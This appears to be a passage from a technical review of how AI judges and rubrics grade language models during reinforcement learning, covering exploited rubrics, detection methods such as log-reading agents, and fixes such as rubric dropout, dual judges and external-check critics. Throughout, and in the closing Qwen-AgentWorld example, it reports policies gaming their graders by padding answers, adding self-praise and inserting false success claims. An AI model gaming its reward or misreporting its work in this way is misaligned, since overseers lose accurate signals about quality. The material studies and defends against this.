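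The rates depend heavily on which model does the final check. With the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores, the number of rubrics counted as exploited was 15 with Opus 5, 30 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 34 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The setting is also unusual because every question is a trap and the attacking model can read the rubric. A policy in training normally sees only the question, but it gets thousands of attempts to discover what scores well.

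#### Attacking a rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) uses a similar attack to repair rubrics. It distinguishes missing criteria from overly vague ones. In its example of a missing criterion, a rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. In its example of a vague criterion, a rubric requires a definition of convergence without specifying what the definition must contain, so a wrong definition passes.

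Their method, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric that a model wrote from the question alone. An attacking model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. A second model call, which doesn't see the rubric, must confirm that the defect is real and substantially harms the answer. A third call revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three without an accepted change.

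Yang and colleagues measured rubric quality by how often the answer known to be better in a pair got the higher score. Ties counted as half, so guessing would get 50%.

| How the model wrote the rubric | Better answer scored higher |
|---|---|
| Directly from the question | 70.1% |
| Criticising its own rubric, without writing a bad answer | 71.7% |
| Writing test answers without deliberate defects | 72.8% |
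| Best competing method | 74.0% |
| RubricArmor | 77.1% |

The second row suggests that a model doesn't find much when asked to imagine what its rubric has missed. It does better when it has to produce an answer that passes the rubric. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals, averaging 4.66 criteria instead of 4.36 on one group of tests, so most of the gain came from better wording and choice of criteria.

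Yang and colleagues then trained three small policies on 2,000 real user questions. Policies trained with RubricArmor's rubrics scored best in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure. For the 7-billion-parameter policy, the best competing method won 40.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, against 39.6% for RubricArmor. After a correction for length, RubricArmor led by 33.6% to 31.9%. One would expect this reversal if the competing method's rubrics had left more room for padding.

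Models from one family graded both the training and the tests, so some of the improvement may not carry over to human readers. RubricArmor also uses the same model to attack, confirm and repair, so it can't fix an omission that this model doesn't identify as a defect. If the model accepted that bicarbonate raises potassium, the padded answer would pass every round.

### Expert writing that scores worse

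Good writers leave things out on purpose, and a rubric that gives points for coverage penalizes this. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta AI, 2026) introduces a way to train models to write, using rubrics aligned with human experts. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (September 2026), the researchers removed a section, such as the introduction, from a published computer-science paper and had a model write a replacement of roughly the same length. AI judges then compared the two versions in both orders.

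The judges preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. Adding a rubric, which is supposed to make judging more careful, strengthened this preference for AI writing. When GPT-5.6 wrote a rubric for each task, the model's version scored higher every time. According to Meta's researchers, these rubrics tended to penalize the human writers for deliberate omissions and to reward breadth and surface fluency.

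The judges were wrong only if the experts' versions were better, which the researchers assumed. That is reasonable for published papers, but nobody had people compare the two versions blind. The study's 38 human judgements instead compared a model's writing before and after training. In 18, the researchers read sections written for their own papers and preferred the trained model's version 16 times. In the other 20, readers of short stories preferred it 19 times.

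The training behind those results used rubrics that the researchers had revised until the experts' sections scored higher. In an early test, seven rounds of revision moved the experts' average lead on held-out papers from −4.2 points to +2.76. Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced that they had "solved the AI slop problem". The human judgements show a clear improvement over the untrained model, but they are few, and almost half came from the researchers. The method also worked much less well on Wikipedia articles. On a scale where human writing scores 10, training raised the model's score from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 7.9.

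## Ways to detect and reduce errors in judged rewards

Meta's researchers repaired their rubrics before training. Other remedies change the judge or how the reward combines its verdicts. A developer also needs a way to notice when a run has gone wrong, because the training reward can keep rising anyway.

### Noticing that a run has gone wrong

A panel of stronger judges can reveal the problem, but it needs verdicts from several expensive models on every criterion at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge at all, which they call the self-internalization gap. A policy that has learned what its rubrics ask for should write much the same answers whether or not it can see them. The calculation has four steps:

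1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each of 300 test prompts.
2. Compute the average log-probability per token that the policy gives each answer with the rubric in view.
3. Compute the same average for the same answer with only the prompt in view.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from that of step 3, and average over all the answers.

In symbols, with ℓ for the average log-probability per token,

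Δ = mean[ ℓ(answer | prompt) − ℓ(answer | prompt, rubric) ].

Δ is normally negative, because the policy wrote the answers with the rubric in view. Suppose the two averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.7 with it. Then Δ is −0.2, and hiding the rubric lowers the probability of a typical token to about 82% of what it was (*e*^−0.2). If training raises Δ to −0.05, that figure rises to about 95%.

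In all four main runs, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the reference panel's score, whereas the training judge's score peaked at or near the end. In the runs with the weak judge, Δ peaked partway through and then levelled off or fell. A developer could therefore compute Δ at each checkpoint and keep the policy from the step where it was highest. Δ also had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score within each run, but this is weaker evidence because any two curves that climb for most of a run will correlate.

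This stopping rule doesn't help when the rubric is flawed. In the medical run with the strong judge, Δ was still rising at the last checkpoint, yet the panel mostly preferred the original model when judging without the rubric. Both halves of the subtraction involve the same rubric, so if the rubric rewards padding, a policy that learns to pad will seem to improve.

#### An agent that reads the training log

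Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that looks for exploitation in the training log. It sees the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not which part of a score came from the planted bias. The agent compares early answers with late ones, guesses what behavior the policy has learned, and writes code to count it. It then narrows down the step at which the behavior became established. If no guess passes these checks, the agent doesn't flag exploitation.

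Wang and colleagues had planted the biases, so they had a reference date for when each exploitation began. They compared their agent with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and with monitors that examine each training step separately.

| Detector | Total distance from the reference dates | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' agent, better version | 120 steps over 6 runs | 0 |
| Claude Code, best of four models | 198 steps over 6 runs | 0 |
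| Claude Code, worst of four models | 420 steps over 6 runs | 0 |
| Step-by-step monitor, better version | 217 steps over 3 runs | 3 |

Most of the agent's 120 steps came from the run with the layout bonus. The layout spread so gradually that its start could fall anywhere between steps 301 and 443, depending on the threshold, and the agent's answer of 383 lies inside that range. The step-by-step monitors probably missed half the runs because a single answer with a blessing or some self-praise can look harmless, and the problem is visible only when such answers become common.

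This comparison doesn't measure false alarms, because all six runs contained exploitation. Each run also had just one crude bias, which is easier to count than several subtle ones. The agent's most useful feature may be that its alarm comes with evidence a person can check against the stored answers. The developer still has to fix the reward.

### Changing the judge

#### Two judges and their disagreements

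In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions, keeping the rubrics fixed and changing only the judge. On the English part of HealthBench, the untrained policy scored 0.257, and the trained policies scored between 0.296 and 0.339. The difference between the best and worst judges (0.043) was about as large as the gain from training with the worst judge (0.039).

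Training on the average of two judges' ratings worked less well than training with the better judge alone. Policies scored 0.296 when trained with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 0.338 with DeepSeek-V3.1, and 0.307 with the average of their ratings. Liu and colleagues propose RaRE, which changes the average in two ways.

The first is to weight each judge by its confidence. A judge that returns a rating of 4 may have put all its probability on 4 or spread it over several ratings. RaRE reads the probability of each rating from 1 to 5 and computes their mean *E* and variance. The judge's weight is

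*c* = 1/(1 + variance).

Suppose one judge puts all its probability on a rating of 4, so its *E* is 4 and its weight is 1. Another splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4, so its *E* is 3, its variance is 1 and its weight is 0.5. The combined rating is (1 × 4 + 0.5 × 3)/1.5 = 3.67, compared with a plain average of 3.5.

RaRE also ignores answers on which the judges strongly disagree. When their ratings are more than 1.2 points apart, it replaces the answer's reward with the mean reward of the remaining answers in the group. The answer's advantage is then zero, so GRPO neither encourages nor discourages it.

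| Judges in training | HealthBench |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 |
| Both, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| Both, plain average, ignoring disagreements | 0.295 |
| Both, weighted by confidence, ignoring disagreements | 0.364 |

GPT-4o-mini also graded this test, so the results could have favored policies trained with it. To check, Liu and colleagues had GLM-5.3-Flash, from another model family, regrade the same answers. RaRE still scored highest, at 0.355, while the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini alone dropped to 0.308. The two judges cost $4.46 for a training run, about a quarter of the cost of using GPT-4o, and GPT-4o produced a weaker policy.

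The size of the gain is uncertain. When Liu and colleagues varied the threshold for the Gemini and DeepSeek pair, ignoring 5% of answers raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but ignoring 2% lowered it to 0.273. That pattern has no obvious explanation, so some of it is probably variation between training runs. On GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, RaRE scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, a difference that wasn't statistically significant over five runs.

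One of the ignored answers concerned a child who refuses to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required the answer to say that nobody should override her refusal, but it argued that doing so could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99, while a newer DeepSeek model rated it 1.96. In four runs with this pair of judges, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating to 99.6% of the ignored answers, so the method was mostly filtering out one lenient judge's mistakes.

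Ignoring such an answer prevents undeserved credit, but it doesn't make the policy less likely to write it. The same thing happens when one judge correctly flags a danger that the other misses. If both judges make the same mistake, as Kohli's results suggest they often will, RaRE doesn't filter out the answer because the judges agree.

#### Letting a program give the verdict

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to read answers to questions about images and a program to decide whether they are right. For example, if a criterion requires the answer to give a bar's height as 45, a model called the extractor returns the height stated in the policy's answer, and a program compares it with 45. An ordinary judge handles criteria that can't be reduced to a value.

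The extractor is not given the image or the number 45, because with them it might fill in the right height for an answer that never gives one. Yu and colleagues also forbid criteria that ask the extractor for a yes-or-no verdict, since the program would then only be checking the extractor's judgment. About 61% of the criteria in the extractor's training data had a program check.

They tested the design on 1,000 answers constructed to be faulty. The table shows how often three kinds of faulty answer got undeserved credit.

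| Set-up | No final answer | Plausible but wrong | Written to fool the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Model can see the image | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Model can see the correct value | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No program | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

On ordinary answers, all four set-ups were between 94.6% and 95.3% accurate, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed these differences. They matter in training because GRPO reinforces faulty answers that get credit. The full method still credited 18% of the answers written to fool it. On those answers, undeserved credit was more common for criteria with a program check (21.4%) than for judged ones (13.7%). The extractor can still report a value that the answer doesn't state definitively, and the program can't detect this.

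Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on three datasets and tested it on 15 benchmarks. The model averaged 73.5 before training. Rewarding only the final answer raised the average to 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4, depending on the dataset, while their method raised it to 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2. Most of the benchmarks have known answers, so these gains don't depend much on a judge's opinion. But they combine the effect of adding rubrics with that of the program checks, so the test on faulty answers is better evidence for the checks.

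For the bicarbonate question, this method could reliably establish whether an answer recommends 150 milliequivalents, but not whether that dose is safe.

### Changing the rubric

#### Leaving out criteria at random

A policy that learns a shortcut for satisfying a common criterion, such as "well organized", can earn points with it at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the shortcut less reliable by randomly removing 30 to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step. All the answers in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria, because GRPO compares their scores with each other.

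Suppose two answers each lead their group's average by 3 points. The first gains all 3 points on a single criterion, while the second gains 1 point on each of three criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both leads average 1.5 points. The variance of each lead is the chance of removal times the chance of survival times the sum of the squared contributions, which is 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 for the first answer and 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 for the second. The policy therefore gets a steadier signal from improvement across several criteria than from the same total gain on one. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as intuition and don't claim to have shown that it explains their results.

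They trained policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. To track quality, they used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, to grade answers to questions from other datasets. The table shows the scores Claude gave the 8-billion-parameter policies.

| Test and training | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| HealthBench Hard, about half removed | 31.5 | 30.1 |
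| ResearchQA, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| ResearchQA, about half removed | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On ResearchQA, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 with the full rubric. The peak scores with and without dropout were close, so a developer who could stop every run at its peak would gain little from dropout. It is mainly useful for limiting the damage from training too long, and it requires no extra judging because the judge reads the whole rubric anyway.

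Removing 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than removing none. Dropout also works less well when several criteria cover the same requirement. If a requirement appears twice and each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being removed, both copies are removed only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, at least one copy remains and still rewards the same trick. Removing similar criteria together improved the late scores further at every model size.

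#### Making criteria count together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) introduces ProRubric, a method that limits how far minor strengths can offset a serious fault. A model sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids the failure specified for that group, such as delaying urgent care.

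The shortened bicarbonate rubric could have a dosing group, worth 9 points, for recommending 150 milliequivalents and not allowing all 780 at once. The calculation and the base deficit would form a second group, worth 5 points.

| Answer | Weighted sum | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
| A: right dose and calculation | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| B: all three merits, but allows the overdose | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| C: calculation and base deficit, no dose | 0.64 | 0.36 |
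| D: right dose only | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Grouping clearly improves the ranking by putting the dangerous answer B below D. However, it also gives A no credit for showing its calculation, because A includes no interpretation of the base deficit.

The main experiment scored a 4-billion-parameter policy in two ways. Coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score. Appropriateness is based on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was not used in training, graded responses against both sets of criteria.

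| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, response limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

When a user wrote "My baby has a fever," the policy trained on a weighted sum replied with 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria for the case, while ProRubric's reply met both at half the length.

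Mahmoud and colleagues blamed missing criteria for declines like this. The arithmetic contributes too, since two of the alternatives in the table keep every criterion word for word and still recover about a third of the loss. Length alone doesn't explain the decline, because answers that were 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate.

The case for ProRubric in particular is weaker. In medicine, asking the judge for one overall rating with the rubric in view, as Gunjal and colleagues did in their best version, worked equally well, and both methods left the policy's answers far less appropriate than before training. Training the model to imitate RubricHub's example answers, without reinforcement learning, raised appropriateness to 66.3 and matched ProRubric's coverage. But imitation lowered the GPQA-Diamond score by 5 points, while ProRubric raised it by about 3. ProRubric also did better than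 the weighted sum on average across seven benchmarks in medicine, science, writing and dialogue.

#### Revising the rubric as the policy changes

A rubric written before training can't cover every habit the policy picks up later. *DR Tulu* handles this by adding criteria based on the policy's latest reports. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a similar method in which o3-mini makes eight pairwise comparisons of answers and turns what it finds into new criteria.

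Two versions of this method trained a 7-billion-parameter policy better than fixed human-written rubrics or a judge's ratings did. The test rubrics stayed fixed and included none of the new criteria, so the policy can't have improved simply by learning criteria that were also on the test. This is good evidence that the policy learned something more general from the revisions. But a rubric-based test can miss the same faults as the training rubrics, and o3-mini can add a criterion only for a difference it detects.

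DR Tulu's instructions also require the policy to support every substantial claim with evidence it has retrieved, and to mark the exact words that each source supports. A judge or a person can then compare the claim with the source rather than relying only on how confident the report sounds.

### Writing criteria from the best answers

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most optimistic account of rubrics. It argues that policies exploit a reward mainly because the reward doesn't distinguish excellent answers from merely great ones, and that rubrics are well suited to fixing this.

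In best-of-16 sampling, mistakes at the top of the ranking matter most because the developer keeps only the answer the grader ranks first. The grader can confuse the tenth-best answer with the eleventh without changing the result. GRPO uses the whole ranking, so errors lower down also matter early in training. But as the policy improves, most of its answers become good, and the reward depends increasingly on telling good answers apart.

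A reward model needs examples of excellent answers to learn what distinguishes them, but the untrained policy rarely writes any. A developer can get them from a stronger model, but a reward model trained directly on them may learn to recognise the stronger model's style rather than the answers' quality. A rubric can avoid this because it states what makes an answer better and leaves out incidental features such as phrasing. Zhang, Wang and colleagues have a model write criteria that distinguish between great answers from varied sources. They report that the resulting rewards substantially reduced over-optimization, in which true quality falls as the reward keeps rising.

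RubricHub provides some independent support, since criteria based on comparisons of excellent answers gave its policy a small further gain on HealthBench. When Mahmoud and colleagues used RubricHub's rubrics with a strong judge, the training reward and the panel's score stayed close throughout. A good rubric with a good judge can support a long training run without the collapse that Gao and colleagues found with learned reward models.

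However, the panel rated the same policies' answers worse when it judged without the rubric. Comparing excellent answers helps a rubric reward the qualities that distinguish them from each other. The comparison is less likely to produce a criterion that penalizes a false claim about potassium, because excellent answers seldom contain one.

### Training a critic to find the error

Wu and colleagues used a critic to find false claims in biographies, with Wikipedia as the external check. This critic can catch errors that no rubric writer thought of.

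The reasoning starts from the fact that an answer is fully correct only if it meets every possible criterion. Let *R* be 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The answer is then correct if the lowest value of *R* over all criteria is 1. Nobody can list every criterion, so the critic searches for one that fails. Training becomes a contest,

max over policies, min over critics, of the average *R*(prompt, answer, criterion),

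in which the policy tries to leave no errors and the critic tries to find one.

Wu and colleagues tested which parts of this matter by training a 4-billion-parameter policy to write eight-sentence biographies.

| Training | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 |
| Critic trained alongside the policy | 21.6 | 4.8 |
| Critic that never changes | 17.8 | 3.8 |
| External check replaced by random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 |

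The policy got slightly worse when the verdicts were random, so the benefit depends on the external check. The fixed critic led to the fewest false claims, but partly because the policy wrote fewer claims overall. When the critic kept learning, the policy wrote fewer false claims and more true ones.

The method also works for programs, where the critic proposes a test case that the policy's code may fail. It raised one 7-billion-parameter model's average score on several coding benchmarks from 50.8 to 53.2. Training the same model with the dataset's own tests raised the score to 52.3, and training it with a learned reward model lowered the score to 49.1. The method used 192,000 test runs, while training with the dataset's tests used 7.86 million. When Wu and colleagues kept the critic fixed, the share of its test cases that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds, because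 the policy learned to avoid the bugs this critic tested for.

A critic reviewing the padded bicarbonate answer could object to its claim that the treatment raises potassium. A medical reference would confirm the objection, and the answer would lose its reward even though no criterion mentions the error. But if the critic objected that the answer explains the danger poorly, no reference could settle the matter, and a judge would again have to decide.

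### Which remedies add independent evidence

| Remedy | What it relies on | Independent evidence about the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-internalization gap | The policy's own probabilities | No |
| Agent that reads the log | A model's analysis of stored answers | Only for habits that a person can confirm in the text |
| Two judges | Two models' opinions | No |
| Extraction and a program | The answer's stated value and a known target | Yes, if the target is right |
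| Dropout or grouping | The same judge's verdicts, combined differently | No |
| Criteria added during training | A model's comparison of answers | No, unless the criteria refer to sources |
| Criteria from excellent answers | A model's comparison of better answers | No |
| Critic with an external check | A reference work or running code | Yes, for claims that the check covers |

Judges that inspect an agent's files and records also add independent evidence, although they can misread it.

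A remedy can reduce errors without adding evidence. Dropout can reduce the reward a trick earns, and a second judge can show that the first is too lenient. It is harder to prove that the improvement is real. The gains from dropout, from ProRubric, and from RaRE in medicine were measured mainly by other models' verdicts, so a preference that all the models share could be mistaken for quality. ProRubric's test is somewhat stronger because physicians wrote the criteria, but a model still decided whether each answer met them.

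The two remedies with external checks have stronger evidence behind them, because their results can be checked against known answers or Wikipedia, or by running code. Developers could use them wherever a criterion concerns a value or a checkable fact, and use the judge only for the remaining criteria. Blind comparisons by doctors or patients would be the most direct test for those criteria.

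## How much training relies on judges, and what that does to reliability

Judges grade a good deal of current training, but no developer seems to have published an overall share. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the training or data pipelines of the Chinese models Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, and describes these practices as "only partially documented". In the available counts, judges grade almost no tasks in one model, 29% in another, and 95% in one specialised part of a third. In the 95% case, the judge compares answers with known ones, which means that far fewer rewards depend on a judge's opinion alone.

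### What the technical reports disclose

*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on an open model, has the clearest count of how many training prompts rely on a judge. Programs grade the answers to prompts in maths, coding and precise instructions. For general chat, the language model Qwen3 32B gives each answer a score from 0 to 1. Chat makes up 20% of the reinforcement learning prompts for the reasoning version (21,387 of 104,869) and 29% for the version that answers directly (49,950 of 171,950).

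Two of the three chat datasets come with reference answers, which the judge can compare with the policy's answers. The third, WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, seems to have none, but it supplies only 7% of the prompts in the first case and 11% in the second. A reference answer is less useful for judging a request with many good answers than for judging an exam question.

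Judges that work from a known answer are common in science and maths, because programs often reject correct answers written in an unexpected way. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that replacing a standard maths checker with a model on such questions improved results by 2.0% on average. In *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues use a judge only to recheck maths answers that a program has marked wrong. The judge can therefore only add credit, so any mistake it makes that changes a reward gives undeserved credit. Someone can still find those mistakes later, because the answer key remains available.

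NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a model trained specifically for reasoning on 90% science, 5% maths and 5% programming problems, with a judge checking the science and maths answers. By contrast, JetBrains's *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) states that every reinforcement learning prompt has a programmatic correctness check. Mellum2's grading system also includes a judge for free-form answers, so it may judge a few tasks, but the checkers the report describes for each kind of task are programs.

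| Report | A program decides | A judge compares with a known or reference answer | A judge assesses quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3*, reasoning version | Maths, code, precise instructions (79.6%) | Exam questions and some chat (13.6%) | Other chat (6.8%) |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, reasoning model | Code (5%) | Science and maths (95%) | None |
| Senghaas and colleagues | Code, logic, software projects | Maths and science | None listed |
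| *Step 3.5 Flash* | Logic, code, instructions | Science, maths, searches | Open-ended requests, research reports |
| *Mellum2 Technical Report* | Apparently all prompts | None listed | None listed |

A training stage's name doesn't reliably show how its tasks are graded. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) applies the label "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) to a stage that also covers chat, safety and office work. *GLM-5* (2026) describes combining rules, reward models and AI judges in general training, so a single task may have several graders.

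### Judged rewards that reach a model indirectly

Counting judged tasks can miss much of a judge's influence, as the training of Nemotron 3.5 Super shows. NVIDIA first trained several specialised models, called teachers. The agentic teacher learned from executable tasks. The alignment teacher, which specialises in chat, learned mainly from a judge that compared each of its answers with a fixed answer from another model, Gemma 4 31B.

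The main model then learned from the teachers. It wrote an answer, the teacher for that subject calculated its own probability of choosing each token, and training moved the model's probabilities towards the teacher's. This stage used no grader, and therefore no judged rewards.

The first round of this process used 15,360 prompts and sent 20% of them to the alignment teacher. The second used 40,960 and sent 30%, so the alignment teacher handled 27% of the prompts across both rounds. The alignment and reasoning teachers together handled 34%. The main model could pick up a bias that the alignment teacher learned from its judge, and an auditor of the last stage would find no judge verdicts to examine.

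### Five meanings of "share"

A claim about the share of judged rewards could refer to any of five quantities:

- **Tasks:** the proportion of prompts that a judge may grade.
- **Rollouts:** the proportion of attempts that a judge actually grades.
- **Computing cost:** the proportion of time or money that judging uses.
- **Weight:** how much the judge's score counts when a reward combines several scores.
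- **Influence:** how much of the change to the policy's weights comes from the judge's scores.

In Senghaas and colleagues' data, maths and science make up 69% of the problems in domains with published counts (50,500 of 72,900). But if the program accepts 70% of the answers to a maths problem, only the other 30% go to the judge. The counts also don't show how often each problem was used in training.

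Scoring can be slow even when a judge determines only part of the reward. *CogEvol* (2026), which trains models to make slides and interactive pages, bases 60% of the reward for slides on a judge's score and 40% on a program that checks their geometry. The slides must be rendered as images before either can score them, and computing rewards takes up most of the running time.

Under GRPO, influence differs from all of these, because a reward affects the policy only when it differs from others in its group. In Olmo 3, 20% of the reasoning prompts go to a judge. Suppose that rewards are identical in 44% of the program-graded groups, the rate that Bay and Yearick calculated for a large maths dataset, and are never identical in judged groups. The training software discards groups with identical rewards, so judged prompts would make up 31% of those that remain.

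The size of the reward differences within each group matters too. Suppose half the answers in each remaining program-graded group are right and half are wrong, so every reward is 0.5 from the mean. Suppose also that half the answers in each judged group score 0.6 and half score 0.8, so every reward is only 0.1 from the mean. Olmo 3's version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the judged answers get much smaller advantages.

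| What someone counts in this example | Judged share |
|---|---|
| Prompts | 20% |
| Groups left after discarding ties | 31% |
| Total size of the advantages, with division by the standard deviation | 31% |
| Total size of the advantages, without division | 8% |

Only the first figure comes from *Olmo 3*. The others depend on the assumed scores, and the judge's real influence would also depend on answer length. But even with the same dataset, that influence can be larger or smaller than the judge's share of the prompts.

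### What the 9:1 ratio in Qwen-AgentWorld counts

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, combines a rubric score and a rule-based score into one reward at a ratio of 9:1. The ratio does not mean that a judge grades 90% of the tasks.

The model learns to predict what a computer environment will return after an agent's action, such as the output of a terminal command. A judge rates each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including factuality and consistency, for a maximum of 25. Some of the data also come with a program that scores correct predictions 25 and incorrect ones 0. If the judge alone grades the rest, its average weight across the dataset is more than 90%.

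Even where both scores exist, a score with 90% of the weight doesn't necessarily have 90% of the influence. The training algorithm, like the related GRPO, compares rewards within a group. The next table shows four invented predictions for the same command.

| Prediction | Judge's score | Program's score | Combined reward | Reward minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 25 | 20.5 | +1.25 |
| B | 20 | 25 | 20.5 | +1.25 |
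| C | 21 | 0 | 18.9 | −0.35 |
| D | 19 | 0 | 17.1 | −2.15 |

The judge scores prediction C highest, but training discourages it because it fails the program's check. The program has 10% of the weight but accounts for 79% of the variance in the rewards, because its scores vary far more than the judge's. If all four predictions failed the check, the program would have no influence and training would favor C.

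These rewards can still be audited when the judged part has a large weight. The training examples come from recorded interactions with real environments, so an auditor can compare a prediction with what the terminal returned. Some details, such as timestamps, legitimately vary, but most factual mistakes should be easy to see. An auditor would have no such record for an essay judged with the same 9:1 weighting.

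### The growth of office tasks

If judged rewards are becoming more common, office work is a likely reason. Barber and Denain interviewed nine people by phone or video and nine in writing. They name unit tests and judges with rubrics as the typical graders but give no proportions. Maths and coding tasks came first, and the interviewees now see strong growth in office tasks such as filing reports, updating customer records and working with spreadsheets. A founder of a start-up that builds such tasks expected them to "explode this year", while another interviewee thought maths might be shrinking. People who sell training tasks have a reason to be optimistic about demand, but they also see what developers order.

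Some office tasks can be graded without a judge, so adding more office tasks to training doesn't necessarily mean more judging. In one of Barber and Denain's examples, the policy builds a pivot table and the grader compares it with a reference solution. The founder thought office tasks appealed to developers partly because their results are quantifiable. Judges become more useful when the product is a report or a presentation. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes a teacher for this kind of work, where the result must satisfy a human evaluator or a judge used in place of one.

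The interviewees' concern about reward hacking applies to tests as well as judges, so it doesn't show that judges are widespread. Barber and Denain add that models had become less prone to hacking rewards over the past year.

### How cost leads to simpler judges

Reinforcement learning needs so many grades that a judge's speed can matter as much as its accuracy. *AgentOmnia* (2026), a paper on training agents for many kinds of application, describes computing judged rewards as a primary bottleneck. Its system also calls a judge whenever a rule-based check fails to run, so judges may grade more attempts than you would expect from the list of tasks.

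In *Agent-R²*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to produce reports, spreadsheets and presentations. A judge that could use tools to inspect the files, like Gandalf or Sauron, was too inefficient for training, so they used Qwen3.6-Plus as a simpler judge. It received the finished files as page images, along with the values and formulas from spreadsheets, and scored each result against a rubric of about 15 criteria and a set of reference files.

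This judge had much more evidence than one that reads only the agent's final message, but it couldn't run a calculation or open another file to check something it was unsure about. Pan and colleagues didn't compare training with the two kinds of judge, so the loss in accuracy is unknown. Qwen3.6-Plus had also written the tasks and rubrics. If it misread a source file when it wrote a criterion, it could easily make the same mistake when judging. Pan and colleagues reduced this risk somewhat by using the reference files, which Claude Opus 4.5 produced, to find and revise unreasonable criteria.

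The final test on GDPval used a tool-using judge from another model family, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Imitating expert examples raised the score from 32.4% to 45.3%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 51.0%. Reinforcement learning without the rubric rewards reached 49.5%, so the rubrics account for only 1.5 points of the gain.

A second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gave similar scores, with a correlation of 0.93 across tasks. The result therefore probably doesn't depend on one judge's quirks, but both judges could still make the same mistakes. Two other results support a real improvement. During reinforcement learning, the score on OfficeQA, which partly uses rule-based matching, rose from 11.4% to 14.8%. The average share of traceable numbers in the finished work rose from 34.6% to 38.8%. Most of the numbers still weren't traceable, which a good overall score can hide.

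### A worked example of undetected credit

Suppose a training run gives 1,000 new credits, 500 from programs and 500 from judges, and 20% of the judges' credits are false. That makes 100 false credits from judges, or 10% of the total. If the judged answers leave no record that could settle their quality, checking saved state can't reveal any of them. These numbers are illustrative, but 20% is within the range that Mahmoud and colleagues measured with a strong judge. At the 65% that their weak judge reached in medicine, false credits from judges would make up about 33% of the total.

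The share of false credits that stored records can't expose falls if some judged answers can be checked. If 40 of the 100 false credits concern known answers, quoted sources or saved files, an auditor has evidence against those 40, and the other 60 make up 6% of all credits. Grading programs also give false credits, but an auditor with the saved state can find many of them by running better tests.

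A 10% rate also doesn't mean that 10% of the policy's changes are harmful, because a false credit given to every answer in a group has no effect in GRPO.

### What follows for measuring progress

#### Rising scores

Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments showed that a rising judged score isn't proof of progress by itself. The Qwen team saw a similar problem while developing *Qwen-AgentWorld*, though they hadn't planted a bias. The policy learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions and to repeat terms from the judge's instructions. Both raised the score without making the predictions more accurate.

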